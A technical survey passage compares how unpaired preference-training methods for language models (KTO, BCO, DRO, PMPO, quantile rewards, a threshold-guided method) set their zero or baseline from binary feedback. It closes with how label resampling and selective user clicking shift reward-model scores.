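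Their method is designed for models that generate images and video, where each sample often gets its own score. It uses the median of all the scores as the threshold, marking samples above it as positive and those below it as negative. Training then pushes the implicit reward, β log(π/π_ref), above zero for positive samples and below zero for negative ones, using the standard loss for a binary classifier. The loss weights each sample by 1 + c·|score − threshold|, with c = 5 in most of the experiments, so clear cases count for more than borderline ones.

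The substitution assumes that, apart from noise, the observed score rises with the true reward in the same way everywhere. It also assumes that a threshold estimated from the overall distribution of scores can replace each prompt's own baseline. Bai and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that a single threshold may be suboptimal when score distributions differ greatly across prompts, and suggest thresholds that vary with the prompt.

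The results are good. The table gives mean scores, where higher is better, from ImageReward, a model that rates images as people might, and VideoReward, a similar model for video.

| Generator and training data | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO variant | Threshold-guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion v1.4, scored images | 0.14 | 0.23 | – | 0.35 |
| Meissonic, scored images | 0.82 | 0.92 | – | 0.94 |
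| Stable Diffusion v1.5, human votes | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Wan 1.3B, scored videos | −2.09 | −1.69 | −1.37 | −1.18 |

For images, supervised fine-tuning means imitating only the samples above the threshold. The threshold-guided method also beat an image version of DPO, the pairwise method of Rafailov and colleagues, which scored 0.37 in the third row's test. Two other methods in that comparison have the same reported scores as the untrained model on two of the three sets of test prompts, so beating them is weak evidence for the threshold-guided method.

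These experiments are much weaker evidence for a global zero than for the method as a whole. The row with human votes comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people choose between two images made from the same prompt. Bai and colleagues turned these choices into scores by counting each image's wins. As with other labels converted from comparisons, this removes most of the difference between easy and hard prompts before the threshold is applied. The cut-off also can't have been a plain median of the scores, because only 26% of the samples are positive (237,530, against 690,538 negative).

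The experiments with scored images use absolute scores, but the reported results compare the trained model with the untrained one and with supervised fine-tuning on the same positives. The improvement shows that learning from negative samples helps, which could be true even if many samples near the line have the wrong sign. None of the reported tests sets a separate threshold for each prompt, so they don't measure how much worse the results are with a global one.

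The position of the line matters. Training on the vote data gave ImageReward scores on the Pick-a-Pic test prompts of 0.68 with the line at the 30th percentile and 0.67 at the 50th. The score was lower with the line at the 10th percentile (0.49) or the 70th (0.38).

Richemond and colleagues come closer to measuring how much sharing a baseline hurts performance. Their method learns the baseline with a second network. With one baseline value for each batch of training examples, the trained model beat the starting model in 72.1% of comparisons. With one for each token, the small chunk of text that a model writes at each step, it won 76.6%. Token-level values also vary within a response, so the gap isn't purely due to differences between prompts.

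The weights in the threshold-guided loss may also offset some of the wrong labels. In the two-prompt example, the cut-off of 4 is the median of the four rewards. Suppose training includes all four responses equally often and the policy can give no others. With c = 5 and β = 1, the loss on the easy prompt is lowest when the 5 has 40% of the probability and the 6 has 60%. On the hard prompt it is lowest when the 3 has all of it. Both wrongly labelled responses move in the right direction, because raising the probability of one response to a prompt lowers the other's, and the response further from the threshold has the larger weight. But this requires training on several responses to the same prompt, and in the scored-image experiments each prompt had a single score. If the 5 is the only recorded response to the easy prompt, nothing in the loss on that prompt stops its probability from rising.

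Bai and colleagues also offer three theoretical guarantees, two of which concern the threshold-guided loss itself. As the dataset grows, the trained parameters converge to the ones that minimise this loss on unlimited data, and the average error shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n samples. These results are standard for estimators of this type, and they don't establish whether minimising the loss gives a policy close to π*.

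The remaining guarantee is meant to supply that connection by bounding the probability that a sample gets the wrong sign, judged against β log Z(x). The bound is a multiple of the error in estimating the threshold plus the noise in the scores, with no term for how much β log Z(x) varies between prompts. In the two-prompt example, the threshold is exactly the median and the scores have no noise, so the bound would be zero, yet half of the labels have the wrong sign. The proof assumes that the global threshold is the correct boundary, so the result holds only when the assumption it was supposed to justify is true.

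### If acceptability is the aim

One can reply that the labels in the example are fine and the objective is wrong. A developer might care less about turning good answers into excellent ones than about giving users answers that meet a standard, and that standard shouldn't change with the model's ability. On this view, calling the 3 an improvement rewards the model for an answer that is less bad but still below the standard.

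Dymetman gives some support for this. A target such as "90% of responses should be valid" means the same thing for any starting model, but a value of β does not. A model with a good rate of 10% needs a β of about 0.23 to reach 90%, one with a good rate of 50% needs about 0.45, and one already at 90% needs no change. The same arithmetic applies to prompts of different difficulty. A shared acceptance rate is therefore a coherent goal, though no single β will achieve it on every prompt.

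Safety looks like the most natural application. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes that responses only need to clear a reward threshold on attributes such as harmlessness, and reports that about 90% of responses scoring above −12 on its reward model were harmless. That is useful as a single threshold for all prompts, although the rate could be much lower on some kinds of prompt. Wang and colleagues similarly counted a response as good on harmlessness if it beat a canned refusal such as "I can't answer that". They found that no canned reply was a suitable baseline for helpfulness, so they used their 85th-percentile rule there.

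If only acceptability matters, however, the reward is 0 or 1 and the closed form applies. In the two-prompt example, both easy responses are good, so p = 1, the baseline is 1 and neither response should change. Both hard responses are bad, so p = 0, the baseline is 0 and again neither should change. The labels are correct in this case, but a loss that keeps pushing the 5 up and the 3 down is still not justified. The model also has nothing to learn on either prompt. This seems right for the easy one, but on the hard one, moving from 1 to 3 would presumably bring the model closer to a response people could accept.

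Disagreement among readers also brings the per-prompt baseline back. Wang and colleagues define the aim of alignment as sampling from the reference policy's responses on the condition that they are good. This is a goal about acceptability, and it corresponds to using log P(good) as the reward with β = 1. Z(x) is then simply the prompt's good rate, and the best policy multiplies each response's probability by

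P(good | x,y) / (good rate of x)

A response that 60% of readers accept becomes three times as likely on a prompt where the good rate is 20%, but a quarter less likely on one where it is 80%. So a shared standard determines whether training raises or lowers a response's probability only when labellers nearly always agree on whether the response meets it.

Grading each response by its rank among the reference policy's responses to the same prompt makes the baseline equal on all prompts. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) does this, which is why its partition function Z is known exactly. For ranks spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β = 1, the baseline is 0.54. But ranks are relative, so the developer gets the same zero point for training on every prompt by giving up the absolute judgment that made binary labels attractive.

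## How unpaired training methods choose their reference point

Pairwise training needs no reference point. DPO's loss subtracts the implicit reward of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, and the β log Z(x) terms cancel because both responses answer the same prompt. With a single labelled response there is no second reward to subtract, so the method's designer has to choose a value for the reference point.

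An example from the previous section helps compare the methods. A prompt has two equally likely responses, and 60% of users approve of one while 90% approve of the other. With the approval rate as the reward and β = 1, the KL-optimal baseline was 0.76, so the response with 60% approval should become less likely.

### KTO: a reference point from psychology

KTO (Kahneman–Tversky Optimization) is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people choose between gambles. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point, and each further step away from that point matters less to them. They also feel losses more strongly than gains. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments with money, the median person weighted losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

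Ethayarajh and colleagues apply this idea to text, with the implicit reward in place of money:

r̂(x,y) = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

z0 = KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

value of a good response = λ_D · σ(β(r̂ − z0))

value of a bad response = λ_U · σ(β(z0 − r̂))

Training maximises the average value over the labelled examples. The logistic curve σ replaces Tversky and Kahneman's original function, which was numerically unstable, and it also flattens in both directions. The weights λ_D and λ_U are both 1 by default, which removes the loss aversion. Developers change them mainly when one label is much rarer than the other.

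The choice of z0 rests on the assumption that people judge a response against everything else the model might have written. The reference point is therefore the average of r̂ over the current policy's responses, which is the KL divergence.

For the best policy under a drift penalty, β·r̂ equals the reward minus β log Z(x), so z0 corresponds to the average reward of the trained model's own responses. This average is higher than the KL-optimal baseline. In the earlier two-prompt example, the easy prompt (rewards 5 and 6) has a baseline of 5.62 and an average reward after training of 5.73, so z0 = 0.11. The hard prompt (rewards 1 and 3) has a baseline of 2.43 and an average of 2.76, so z0 = 0.33. KTO's reference point, as defined, therefore depends on the prompt.

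### How KTO estimates z0

Measuring the KL divergence properly requires sampling new responses at every training step, which is slow. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead use a microbatch, the few examples processed together. They pair each prompt with the response to the next prompt, and the last prompt with the first response. They then average log(π/π_ref) over these mismatched pairs and set the average to zero if it is negative.

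Suppose a microbatch contains a poem, some tax advice, a recipe and a bug fix. The estimate depends on how much more likely the model has become to give mismatched responses, such as answering a request for a poem with tax advice. If the four log-ratios are −3, 1, 2 and −2, their average is −0.5, which is raised to 0 because the estimate can't be negative. All four examples then use 0 as z0.

Using the matched responses would be easier, but people have often selected them as clearly good or bad, so their implicit rewards are unusually large. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the mismatched estimate is biased, but argue that a person's reference point would be biased too, because people overweight whatever they have recently judged. This is only an analogy, and a microbatch is a random handful of examples that no one person has seen.

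The estimate measures general drift and carries almost no information about any particular prompt, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.33 in the two-prompt example would be lost. If developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on the same good examples, the estimate quickly approaches zero, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest setting z0 to 0 to save the computation. A response to any prompt is then at the reference point if it is exactly as likely as it was before training.

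### What z0 changes during training

Training treats z0 as a constant at each step. The push on a response's log-probability is upward for a good label and downward for a bad one, with a strength proportional to

σ(β(r̂ − z0)) · (1 − σ(β(r̂ − z0)))

An example's weight is 0.25 when r̂ equals z0, 0.10 when β(r̂ − z0) is 2 or −2, and 0.007 when it is 5 or −5. Moving z0 therefore changes how strongly each example counts, but not whether training pushes the output's probability up or down.

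An example far from z0 in either direction has almost no effect. With the usual β of 0.1, the strength falls to 0.007 at a log-ratio 50 away from z0, which a response of several hundred tokens could plausibly reach. The small effect is sensible for a good response far above z0, since the model has already learned it. If a good response is far below z0, the model has made it much less likely despite its label. Ethayarajh and colleagues point out that the label may be wrong, in which case it helps to leave the example out. But if the label is correct and the example is difficult, the model never learns it. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this risk.

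If the weights on good and bad labels are equal, KTO's loss pushes a response up if more than half of its labels are good and down if fewer are, whatever the prompt or z0. This is because the expected value is (2p − 1)·σ(β(r̂ − z0)) plus a constant, where p is the share of the response's labels that are good. In the 60% and 90% example, KTO pushes both responses up, but it pushes the 90% response four times as strongly at the start of training. If the model can give only these two responses, the 60% response loses probability because the two probabilities must add up to 1. But if the log contains only the 60% response, KTO makes it more likely.

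Ethayarajh and colleagues also argue that z0 stops the model from improving its score through broad changes. If training raises the probability of good responses by making a whole style of writing more likely, the KL divergence also rises and r̂ − z0 stays the same. This argument is weaker than it looks because the gradient doesn't pass through z0. A rise in z0 changes the strength of later updates, but the gradient for each update doesn't include that update's effect on z0.

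Their ablations indicate roughly how much these choices matter. They trained a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model grades the responses. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training method | BBH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 52.6 | 53.5 |
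| KTO with z0 fixed at 0 | 49.0 | 49.5 |
| KTO, one response per prompt | 49.9 | 50.0 |
| KTO with log σ in place of σ | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| KTO with a straight line in place of σ | 6.1 | 42.0 |
| DPO | 44.1 | 40.0 |

Removing z0 lowers performance about as much as using one response per prompt, which discards half the data here. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and HumanEval, a programming test, removing z0 changed the scores by 0.2 points or less. Ethayarajh and colleagues give no margins of error for these scores.

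The shape of the curve mattered more than the reference point, z0. If the curve is a straight line, z0 has no effect, because subtracting a constant from a linear function doesn't change its slope. Training then pushes examples without limit, even when they are already far from the reference point, and the BBH score collapses.

The results with one response per prompt are the closest to real thumbs-up data, since the model no longer trains on two responses to the same prompt. In a second test, on the OpenAssistant conversation dataset, this restriction removed 72% of the data. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% for KTO on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. Each figure has a margin of nearly 4 points, so the order of the three is uncertain. KTO clearly works without paired data, even with a crude zero, but these results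 don't show that its zero means the same thing on every prompt.

### What a fixed z0 implies about offsets

Theorem 4.2 of the KTO paper shows that adding a per-prompt offset h(x) to the rewards can change the values KTO assigns without changing any comparison. For example, if β = 1 and two responses have rewards that are 0 and 1 above z0, their values are 0.50 and 0.73, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives the better one a 73% chance of winning. Adding 2 to both rewards leaves that chance at 73% but raises the values to 0.88 and 0.95, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.23 to 0.07.

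The theorem assumes that z0 stays fixed when the reward shifts. If the reference point were an average reward, recalculated after the shift, it would also rise by 2 and the offset would cancel.

The theorem also concerns rewards that people might have in mind. KTO's own implicit reward can't shift in this way, because adding 2 to log(π/π_ref) for every response to a prompt would multiply their total probability, which must equal 1, by 7.4. The theorem does show that comparisons don't determine the reward values, so a policy that fits people's preferences perfectly need not maximise what KTO is designed to maximise.

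Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may explain why KTO's lead over DPO was larger with human judges than with GPT-4. People preferred KTO's answers to the reference answers 72.9% of the time and DPO's 62.1% of the time, compared with 65.2% and 60.0% when GPT-4 was the judge. The explanation is speculative, because the theorem doesn't predict which method people will prefer and the human test had only 214 comparisons for each method.

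### BCO: halfway between good and bad

KTO takes its reference point from a theory of human judgment. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from ordinary classification instead. Their method, BCO, uses β·r̂ as the score of a classifier that predicts the label, with a reference point δ:

loss on a good response = −log σ(β·r̂ − δ)

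loss on a bad response = −log σ(δ − β·r̂)

This is the standard cross-entropy loss. Jung and colleagues prove that it is always larger than the DPO loss on the same responses, so lowering it also lowers a ceiling on the DPO loss. Suppose a prompt has a good response with score a and a bad one with score b, and set δ to 0 for now. Then

(1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b) = 1 + e^(b−a) + e^(−a) + e^b

The logarithm of the left-hand side is the total cross-entropy loss. The DPO loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right, 1 + e^(b−a). The other two terms, e^(−a) and e^b, are positive, so the cross-entropy loss is larger.

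These extra terms depend on the level of the scores. If a = 1 and b = −1, the DPO loss is 0.13 and the cross-entropy loss is 0.63. If both scores rise by 3, the DPO loss stays the same but the cross-entropy loss becomes 2.15. Subtracting δ = 3 from both scores brings the cross-entropy loss back to 0.63. In general, the extra terms are smallest when δ is the midpoint, (a + b)/2.

Jung and colleagues set the reference point δ halfway between the mean implicit reward of all the good examples and that of all the bad ones, because unpaired data have no individual pairs from which to take a midpoint. They update δ as a running average during training and use it for every prompt.

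A shared midpoint can be wrong for every prompt it covers. Suppose the good and bad responses score 1 and −1 on one prompt and 5 and 3 on another. The midpoints are 0 and 4, but the shared δ is 2, so the good response to the first prompt is below the reference point and the bad response to the second is above it. On each prompt, the extra terms add up to 2.77, compared with 0.74 if the prompt's own midpoint were used. The bound still holds, as it does for any δ, but a bound this loose gives little indication of whether the DPO loss is falling.

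BCO does preserve some information that KTO discards. If a share p of the labels on a response are good, BCO's loss is lowest when

β·r̂ = δ + log(p / (1 − p))

so the implicit reward reflects how strongly people approve, where KTO's loss reflects only which side of 50% they are on. In the 60% and 90% example, the two responses should end up 0.41 and 2.20 above δ. With β = 1 and no other responses, the probabilities add up to 1 only if δ is −1.66. For a prompt whose two responses have approval rates of 10% and 40%, δ would have to be +0.94. The required value is −β log Z(x), calculated with the log-odds as the reward, so choosing the right δ is the same problem as finding the KL-optimal baseline. With one shared δ, the trained policy has to compromise.

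The first reports on BCO suggest that a rough δ is better than none. Jung and colleagues trained two models, StableLM-2 with 1.6 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion, on two preference datasets. Both datasets have a good and a bad response to every prompt, so differences between prompts can't explain any effect of δ. Cross-entropy without δ did worse than DPO. Adding δ improved cross-entropy in all four combinations of model and dataset, and the improved version beat DPO in two of them.

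Jung and colleagues also simulated thumbs-up data by taking responses from GPT-3.5 Turbo and counting a helpfulness score of 5 out of 5 as good and anything lower as bad. Adding δ raised StableLM-2's win rate against the original responses from 12.18% to 13.75%, an improvement they acknowledge is slight. The win rate reached 16.16% when they also reweighted the bad examples so that the prompts matched those of the good ones.

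In the same set of experiments, KTO failed to improve StableLM-2 on two of three simulated datasets. This seems to conflict with the KTO ablation above, where switching to log σ, which amounts to cross-entropy, made the model much worse. The reference points, models and tests all differ, and the training settings probably matter too. Jung and colleagues trained every method with a learning rate of 0.000001, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend starting KTO at five times that rate because its adjusted rewards tend to be small.

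### DRO: a learned value for each prompt

Richemond and colleagues take the most direct route to the KL-optimal baseline, which is to learn it. Their method is called Direct Reward Optimisation, or DRO. It trains a second network V(x) alongside the policy, and both minimise the squared error

(r(x,y) − V(x) − β·r̂(x,y))²

For the best policy, the reward minus β log Z(x) equals β·r̂, so the error is zero when V(x) = β log Z(x). Richemond and colleagues prove that this is the only solution if the recorded data include every response the reference policy could give.

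In the 60% and 90% example, r̂ is 0 before training, so the best-fitting V is the average reward, 0.75. The weaker response is 0.15 below this and starts to lose probability, as it should. As the policy changes, V moves to 0.76, where both errors are zero. The labels can be zeros and ones because minimising squared error fits their average.

Many thumbs-up datasets have only one response per prompt, so V could memorise each label, with V(x) = 1 where the recorded response was good and 0 where it was bad. The error would then be zero with the policy unchanged, and the model would learn nothing. The uniqueness proof excludes this case because it assumes full coverage of the responses. In practice, DRO depends on V generalising, for instance by predicting a low approval rate for a coding question from the labels on similar questions. In Richemond and colleagues' experiments, which also used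 UltraFeedback, several responses could share a prompt, so the results may be better than DRO would achieve on a real log of clicks.

Richemond and colleagues criticise KTO for treating Z as constant across the prompts in a batch. This is a fair criticism of KTO's shared estimate of z0, but not of its definition of z0. It also assumes that the goal is to find the best policy under the drift penalty. Ethayarajh and colleagues set out to maximise a model of human utility instead, so missing that policy isn't in itself a failure by their standard. Missing it still matters to a developer who wants a predictable trade-off between approval and drift.

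DRO's first comparison with KTO used T5 language models with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. It used another language model, PaLM 2, to judge which answers were better.

| Comparison | 770M parameters | 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DRO beats starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO beats starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO beats KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

These results don't isolate the effect of a learned V(x), because DRO trained on graded scores while KTO trained only on whether each score was above or below the average of its minibatch. Different prompts shared that average, so an average answer to an easy prompt could count as good and the best answer to a hard one as bad. Richemond and colleagues tuned KTO's drift penalty and left DRO's at its default, but the best of the three values they tried for KTO was the largest, so a larger one might have done better.

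A more informative test compared two versions of DRO. The version with many values of V won 54.9% of direct comparisons with the version that used one value per batch. DRO beat KTO by a considerably larger margin on a model of the same size, so much of its lead over KTO probably came from the graded scores or from other differences between the two losses.

### PMPO: learning from one kind of label

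All three methods so far calculate a reference point explicitly. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by working with probabilities. Its method, PMPO, has the same target as the work by Wang and colleagues in the previous section, which is the reference policy restricted to its good responses. This target multiplies each response's probability under the reference policy by P(good | x,y) / (good rate of x).

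PMPO can approach this target using only good labels by raising the log-probability of the good examples. This amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the responses that people approved of, and it needs no drift penalty. In the 60% and 90% example, the good rate is 75%, so the weaker response should become 0.8 times as likely and the stronger one 1.2 times as likely. Training produces this shift because the stronger response appears more often among the good examples. The reference point is the prompt's own good rate, and training applies it without having to estimate it, as long as the log contains responses in the proportions that the reference policy would produce.

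Learning from bad labels alone is harder. If training only lowers the log-probability of bad responses, it can lower them without limit, and nothing determines where the lost probability goes. It could go to good answers or to gibberish. Abdolmaleki and colleagues rewrite P(good) in the target as 1 − P(bad), and a drift penalty then appears in the objective for each prompt:

−(average of log π over the bad responses) − w · KL(π_ref ‖ π)

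The KL divergence here runs in the opposite direction from the usual one. It grows without limit as the new policy's probability of giving any of the reference policy's responses falls to zero, so it keeps the new policy from losing responses that no one has marked as bad. Abdolmaleki and colleagues report that learning from bad examples fails without this term.

The derivation also implies that the weight w should be 1 divided by the bad rate, the share of the prompt's responses that are bad. The bad rate differs from prompt to prompt, but Abdolmaleki and colleagues use a single constant for w, which developers tune. If each response is always good or always bad, the best policy multiplies the probability of bad responses by (w − 1/bad rate)/(w − 1) and that of good responses by w/(w − 1). The table shows the results for w = 5.

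| Bad rate | Correct w | Good rate before | Good rate after, with w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 1.25 | 20% | 25% |

The constant is right for the easy prompt but far too high for the hard one, where there is the most room for improvement. Lowering it to 2 would suit the middle prompt, but the penalty would be too weak to stop the runaway on the easy prompt. A constant w must therefore be high enough for the prompt with the fewest bad responses.

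The correct w depends on the prompt because the loss averages over each prompt's bad responses separately. If every sampled response had equal weight, prompts with more bad responses would contribute more to the loss, and w = 1 would be correct on all three prompts.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues recommend learning from bad labels for difficult tasks such as coding and maths, where every attempt may fail. This can work if the failed attempts are only a sample of the model's possible responses, because training then moves probability from them to responses the model hasn't tried yet. If the model can't produce a good response, neither the target nor the formula works. Conditioning on success requires some chance of success, and with a bad rate of 100% the best policy under the penalty is the starting policy.

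### Quantile rewards: a known zero on a relative scale

The remaining approach is the rank-based reward of *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, published in 2025, which makes the baseline the same on every prompt. If the original rewards are continuous, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Z is a simple integral:

Z = ∫ e^(t/β) dt from 0 to 1 = β(e^(1/β) − 1)

At β = 0.1, the baseline β log Z is 0.77, so a response should become more likely if it scores higher than 77% of the reference policy's responses. At β = 0.003, one of the lower settings in the experiments, it has to score higher than 98% of them. Training minimises the same squared error as DRO, with the constant β log Z in place of V(x).

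Estimating Z from the original rewards would be infeasible at such settings because the average of e^(r/β) depends almost entirely on rare, very high rewards. For normally distributed rewards and β = 0.1, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples. A rank is much easier to estimate, and the experiments used 1 to 20 reference responses per prompt.

The conversion discards the absolute scale, so the prompt with approval rates of 60% and 90% looks identical to the one with 10% and 40%.

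Binary labels also remove the method's main advantage, because the ranks no longer spread evenly and Z depends on the good rate again. If 10% of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are good, every good response has a rank of 1 and every bad one a rank of 0.9, because 90% of responses are no better than a bad one. If 90% are good, the ranks are 1 and 0.1. The reward gap between good and bad is therefore smallest on the hard prompt, where good responses are rarest. For rewards with few possible values, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* separately derives a way to estimate Z directly from the rewards. With a 0/1 reward, though, the closed form from the previous section gives Z once the good rate is known, and the gap between good and bad stays the same on every prompt.

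The method's own experiments used graded rewards, which were scores from a reward model for chat and the share of tests passed for code. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model passed 32.7% of tests after this training and 30.2% after DPO, with margins of error of about 1 point. Chat was evaluated on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers. When trained on the Magpie-Air dataset, the same model had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% with this method and 47.7% with DPO.

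That chat model's training used only one response from the reference policy per prompt. The estimated rank of a training response was therefore 1 if it scored at least as high as the reference response, and 0 otherwise. In effect, the model learned from good-or-bad labels with a different threshold for each prompt.

### What later comparisons add

The 2024 results come from the first report on each method, written by its own designers. Later tests provide limited evidence. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* trained 225 models per method, but all the alternatives it tested learn from differences between responses. It left out DRO, which had no open implementation, and KTO, on the grounds that its aim was too different and that earlier tests had found it weaker than DPO.

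In their 2026 image and video experiments, Bai and colleagues compared a variant of KTO with their own method, which fixes the reference point for the implicit reward at zero on every prompt. Their method scored slightly higher on images and clearly higher on video, so a fixed zero can do at least as well as KTO's moving estimate. Neither reference point adapts to individual prompts, so the comparison can't show whether one that does would be better.

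The table lists the reference point that each method uses in practice.

| Method | What it takes as zero | Does the zero depend on the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | Average log-ratio of mismatched responses, or 0 if that is negative | By definition yes, as estimated no |
| BCO | Midpoint between the mean implicit rewards of good and bad examples | No |
| DRO | A learned V(x) that approximates the KL-optimal baseline | Yes |
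| PMPO | In effect, the prompt's good rate | Yes |
| Quantile rewards | A fixed rank among the reference policy's responses | The rank doesn't, but the quality at that rank does |

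## How the share of good labels moves the zero

The base rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that are good. A log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could have a base rate of 80% because 80% of users were satisfied and everyone was equally likely to click. It could also have that base rate if only half were satisfied and either the developer discarded three-quarters of the bad labels or satisfied users were four times as likely to click. The log looks the same in all three cases, and a reward model trained on it will give the average response about the same score.

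If the share of good labels is high because the model gives good answers, it reflects the model's quality and needs no correction. If a developer discarded some of the labels, they know the proportions and can undo the change. If users click selectively, the correction depends on what the people who didn't click thought, which the log doesn't record.

### Resampling adds a constant

Developers often resample because one of the two labels is rare. Suppose a developer keeps each good label with probability a₁ and each bad label with probability a₀. If a response has probability p of a good label, the odds among the labels that remain are

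(p / (1 − p)) · (a₁ / a₀)

and taking logarithms gives

log-odds in the training data = true log-odds + log(a₁ / a₀)

The last term is the same for every response to every prompt. *Local case-control sampling* (Fithian and Hastie, 2013) derives this result for a practice that began in epidemiology. Researchers studying a rare disease recruit about as many sick people as healthy ones, fit a model, and then subtract the constant term to recover the risk in the whole population.

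*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would react to a message with a heart. Users did this for about 0.1% of messages, but the developers raised the share to 10% in the training set of a million examples. This increased the odds of a heart from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111, which is equivalent to keeping every message with a heart and one in 111 of the others. The log-odds rose by ln 111, or about 4.71.

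| Score on the resampled data | True chance of a heart |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |
| 99% | 47% |

A developer who took a score of 0.5 as the line between good and bad would encourage responses that fewer than one user in a hundred reacts to. The reported averages also seem to be on the resampled scale. Meta's baseline model had a mean score of 2.2% on a fixed set of prompts but received hearts on only 0.1% of live messages. The prompts may differ from live traffic, so the two figures needn't match exactly, but Han and colleagues describe no correction for the resampling.

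For many purposes, a shifted zero doesn't matter, because adding a constant to every log-odds leaves all rankings unchanged, even between prompts. During training, Meta's developers sampled four responses to a prompt and kept the best, and the shift can't affect that choice. They evaluated the reward model with AUROC, the probability that a random message with a heart outscores a random message without one, because it doesn't depend on the proportions of the two labels. For the same reason, AUROC can't show whether the zero is in the right place.

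The shift changes averages of probabilities because it widens some differences between probabilities and narrows others. Suppose two policies answer the same two prompts, and the reward model's scores are exact for the resampled data.

| Policy | True chance of a heart on each prompt | True average | Score on each prompt | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% and 0.01% | **1.0%** | 69% and 1% | 35% |
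| B | 0.8% and 0.8% | 0.8% | 47% and 47% | **47%** |

Policy A gets more hearts, but policy B has the higher average score. This happens only when the rates are quite uneven, but Meta's average scores closely tracked the live rates of ten models. A developer can avoid the problem by subtracting 4.71 from each log-odds before converting it to a probability and averaging.

The same distortion affects training if the probability is the reward. Doubling the true chance of a heart from 0.1% to 0.2% raises the resampled score by about 8 points. Doubling it from 2% to 4% raises the score by about 13 points, although the true gain is twenty times as large. Resampling therefore shifts training toward prompts where hearts are rare. If the reward is the log-odds, resampling adds the same constant to every reward, so the best policy stays the same.

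Subtracting the constant works only if the model can represent the true log-odds. Fithian and Hastie give an example with an invented disease. Eating oatmeal protects most people from it but raises the risk for the 10% with a family history. A model with a single effect for oatmeal can't represent both. When it is fitted to the whole population, the estimate is that oatmeal multiplies the odds of disease by about 4, because only people with a family history have a risk large enough to influence the fit. The estimate falls to 0.44 when the model is fitted to equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Subtracting the constant corrects the overall level of risk but leaves the effect of oatmeal reversed. A large reward model is much more flexible, so the error is probably smaller, but resampling can still change which prompts it fits best.

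The constant also has to be the same for all the data. Suppose a developer balances good and bad labels separately for each version of a chatbot. If users liked 50% of the old version's answers and 80% of the new version's, balancing leaves the old log-odds unchanged but lowers the new ones by 1.39. An answer that both versions give would then get two different scores, even if users' standards hadn't changed. Balancing the labels within each subject, such as coding or poetry, shifts comparisons between subjects in the same way. The developer can reverse the shift in both cases if someone recorded the original proportions.

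### Selective clicking adds a different amount on each prompt

Most users never touch the thumb buttons. Let c_up(x) be the chance that a satisfied user clicks after a response to prompt x, and c_down(x) the chance that a dissatisfied user does. Assume that people who click do so honestly. If p is the share of all users who are satisfied, then

P(up | clicked) = p·c_up(x) / (p·c_up(x) + (1 − p)·c_down(x))

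The odds of a thumbs-up among the clicks are therefore the true odds multiplied by c_up(x)/c_down(x). Writing logit for the log-odds,

logit P(up | clicked) = logit P(good) + log(c_up(x) / c_down(x))

The resampling formula applies here too, with users doing the sampling. Fithian and Hastie point out that their derivation still holds when the shift varies from case to case. But if the shift depends on the prompt, subtracting a single constant can't remove it.

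Suppose a chatbot's relationship advice and its coding help each satisfy half of users. After relationship advice, 3% of satisfied users and 1% of dissatisfied users click thumbs up or thumbs down to rate the response. After coding help, these rates are reversed, perhaps because programmers with working code move on and those with broken code complain. The ratio of the satisfied users' click rate to the dissatisfied users' is 3 for relationship advice and 1/3 for coding, so 75% of the ratings for relationship advice are positive, compared with 25% for coding. This puts equally good responses 2.2 log-odds units apart. A coding answer would have to satisfy 90% of users to get the same score as relationship advice that satisfies half of them.

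The overall click rate is 2% in both subjects, so it doesn't reveal the distortion. The distortion depends only on the ratio of the two chances. If every user became ten times as likely to click, the developer would have more data, but the distortion would be the same.

The developer also can't work out the ratio from the clicks. After relationship advice, 1.5% of responses get a thumbs-up and 0.5% get a thumbs-down. These two figures aren't enough to determine three unknowns: the share of users who are satisfied, the chance that a satisfied user clicks, and the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks. The explanation above fits the figures, but they would be the same if 75% of users were satisfied and everyone had a 2% chance of clicking. With more data, the developer could measure both percentages more precisely but still couldn't tell which explanation is right.

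Han and colleagues observed that the hearts users send Meta's chatbot cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. It is hard to tell in practice whether the chatbot is better at these or people are more willing to send a heart in an emotional conversation than after a correct tax calculation.

The formula also assumes that the chance of clicking depends on the prompt, not the response. If a friendly tone makes satisfied users more likely to click, the offset differs between two responses to the same prompt, and even the ranking within a prompt can be wrong. Han and colleagues noticed that people often use a heart to end a conversation, so a warm goodbye may get more hearts than an equally good answer in the middle of one.

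### Why a missing click is not a bad label

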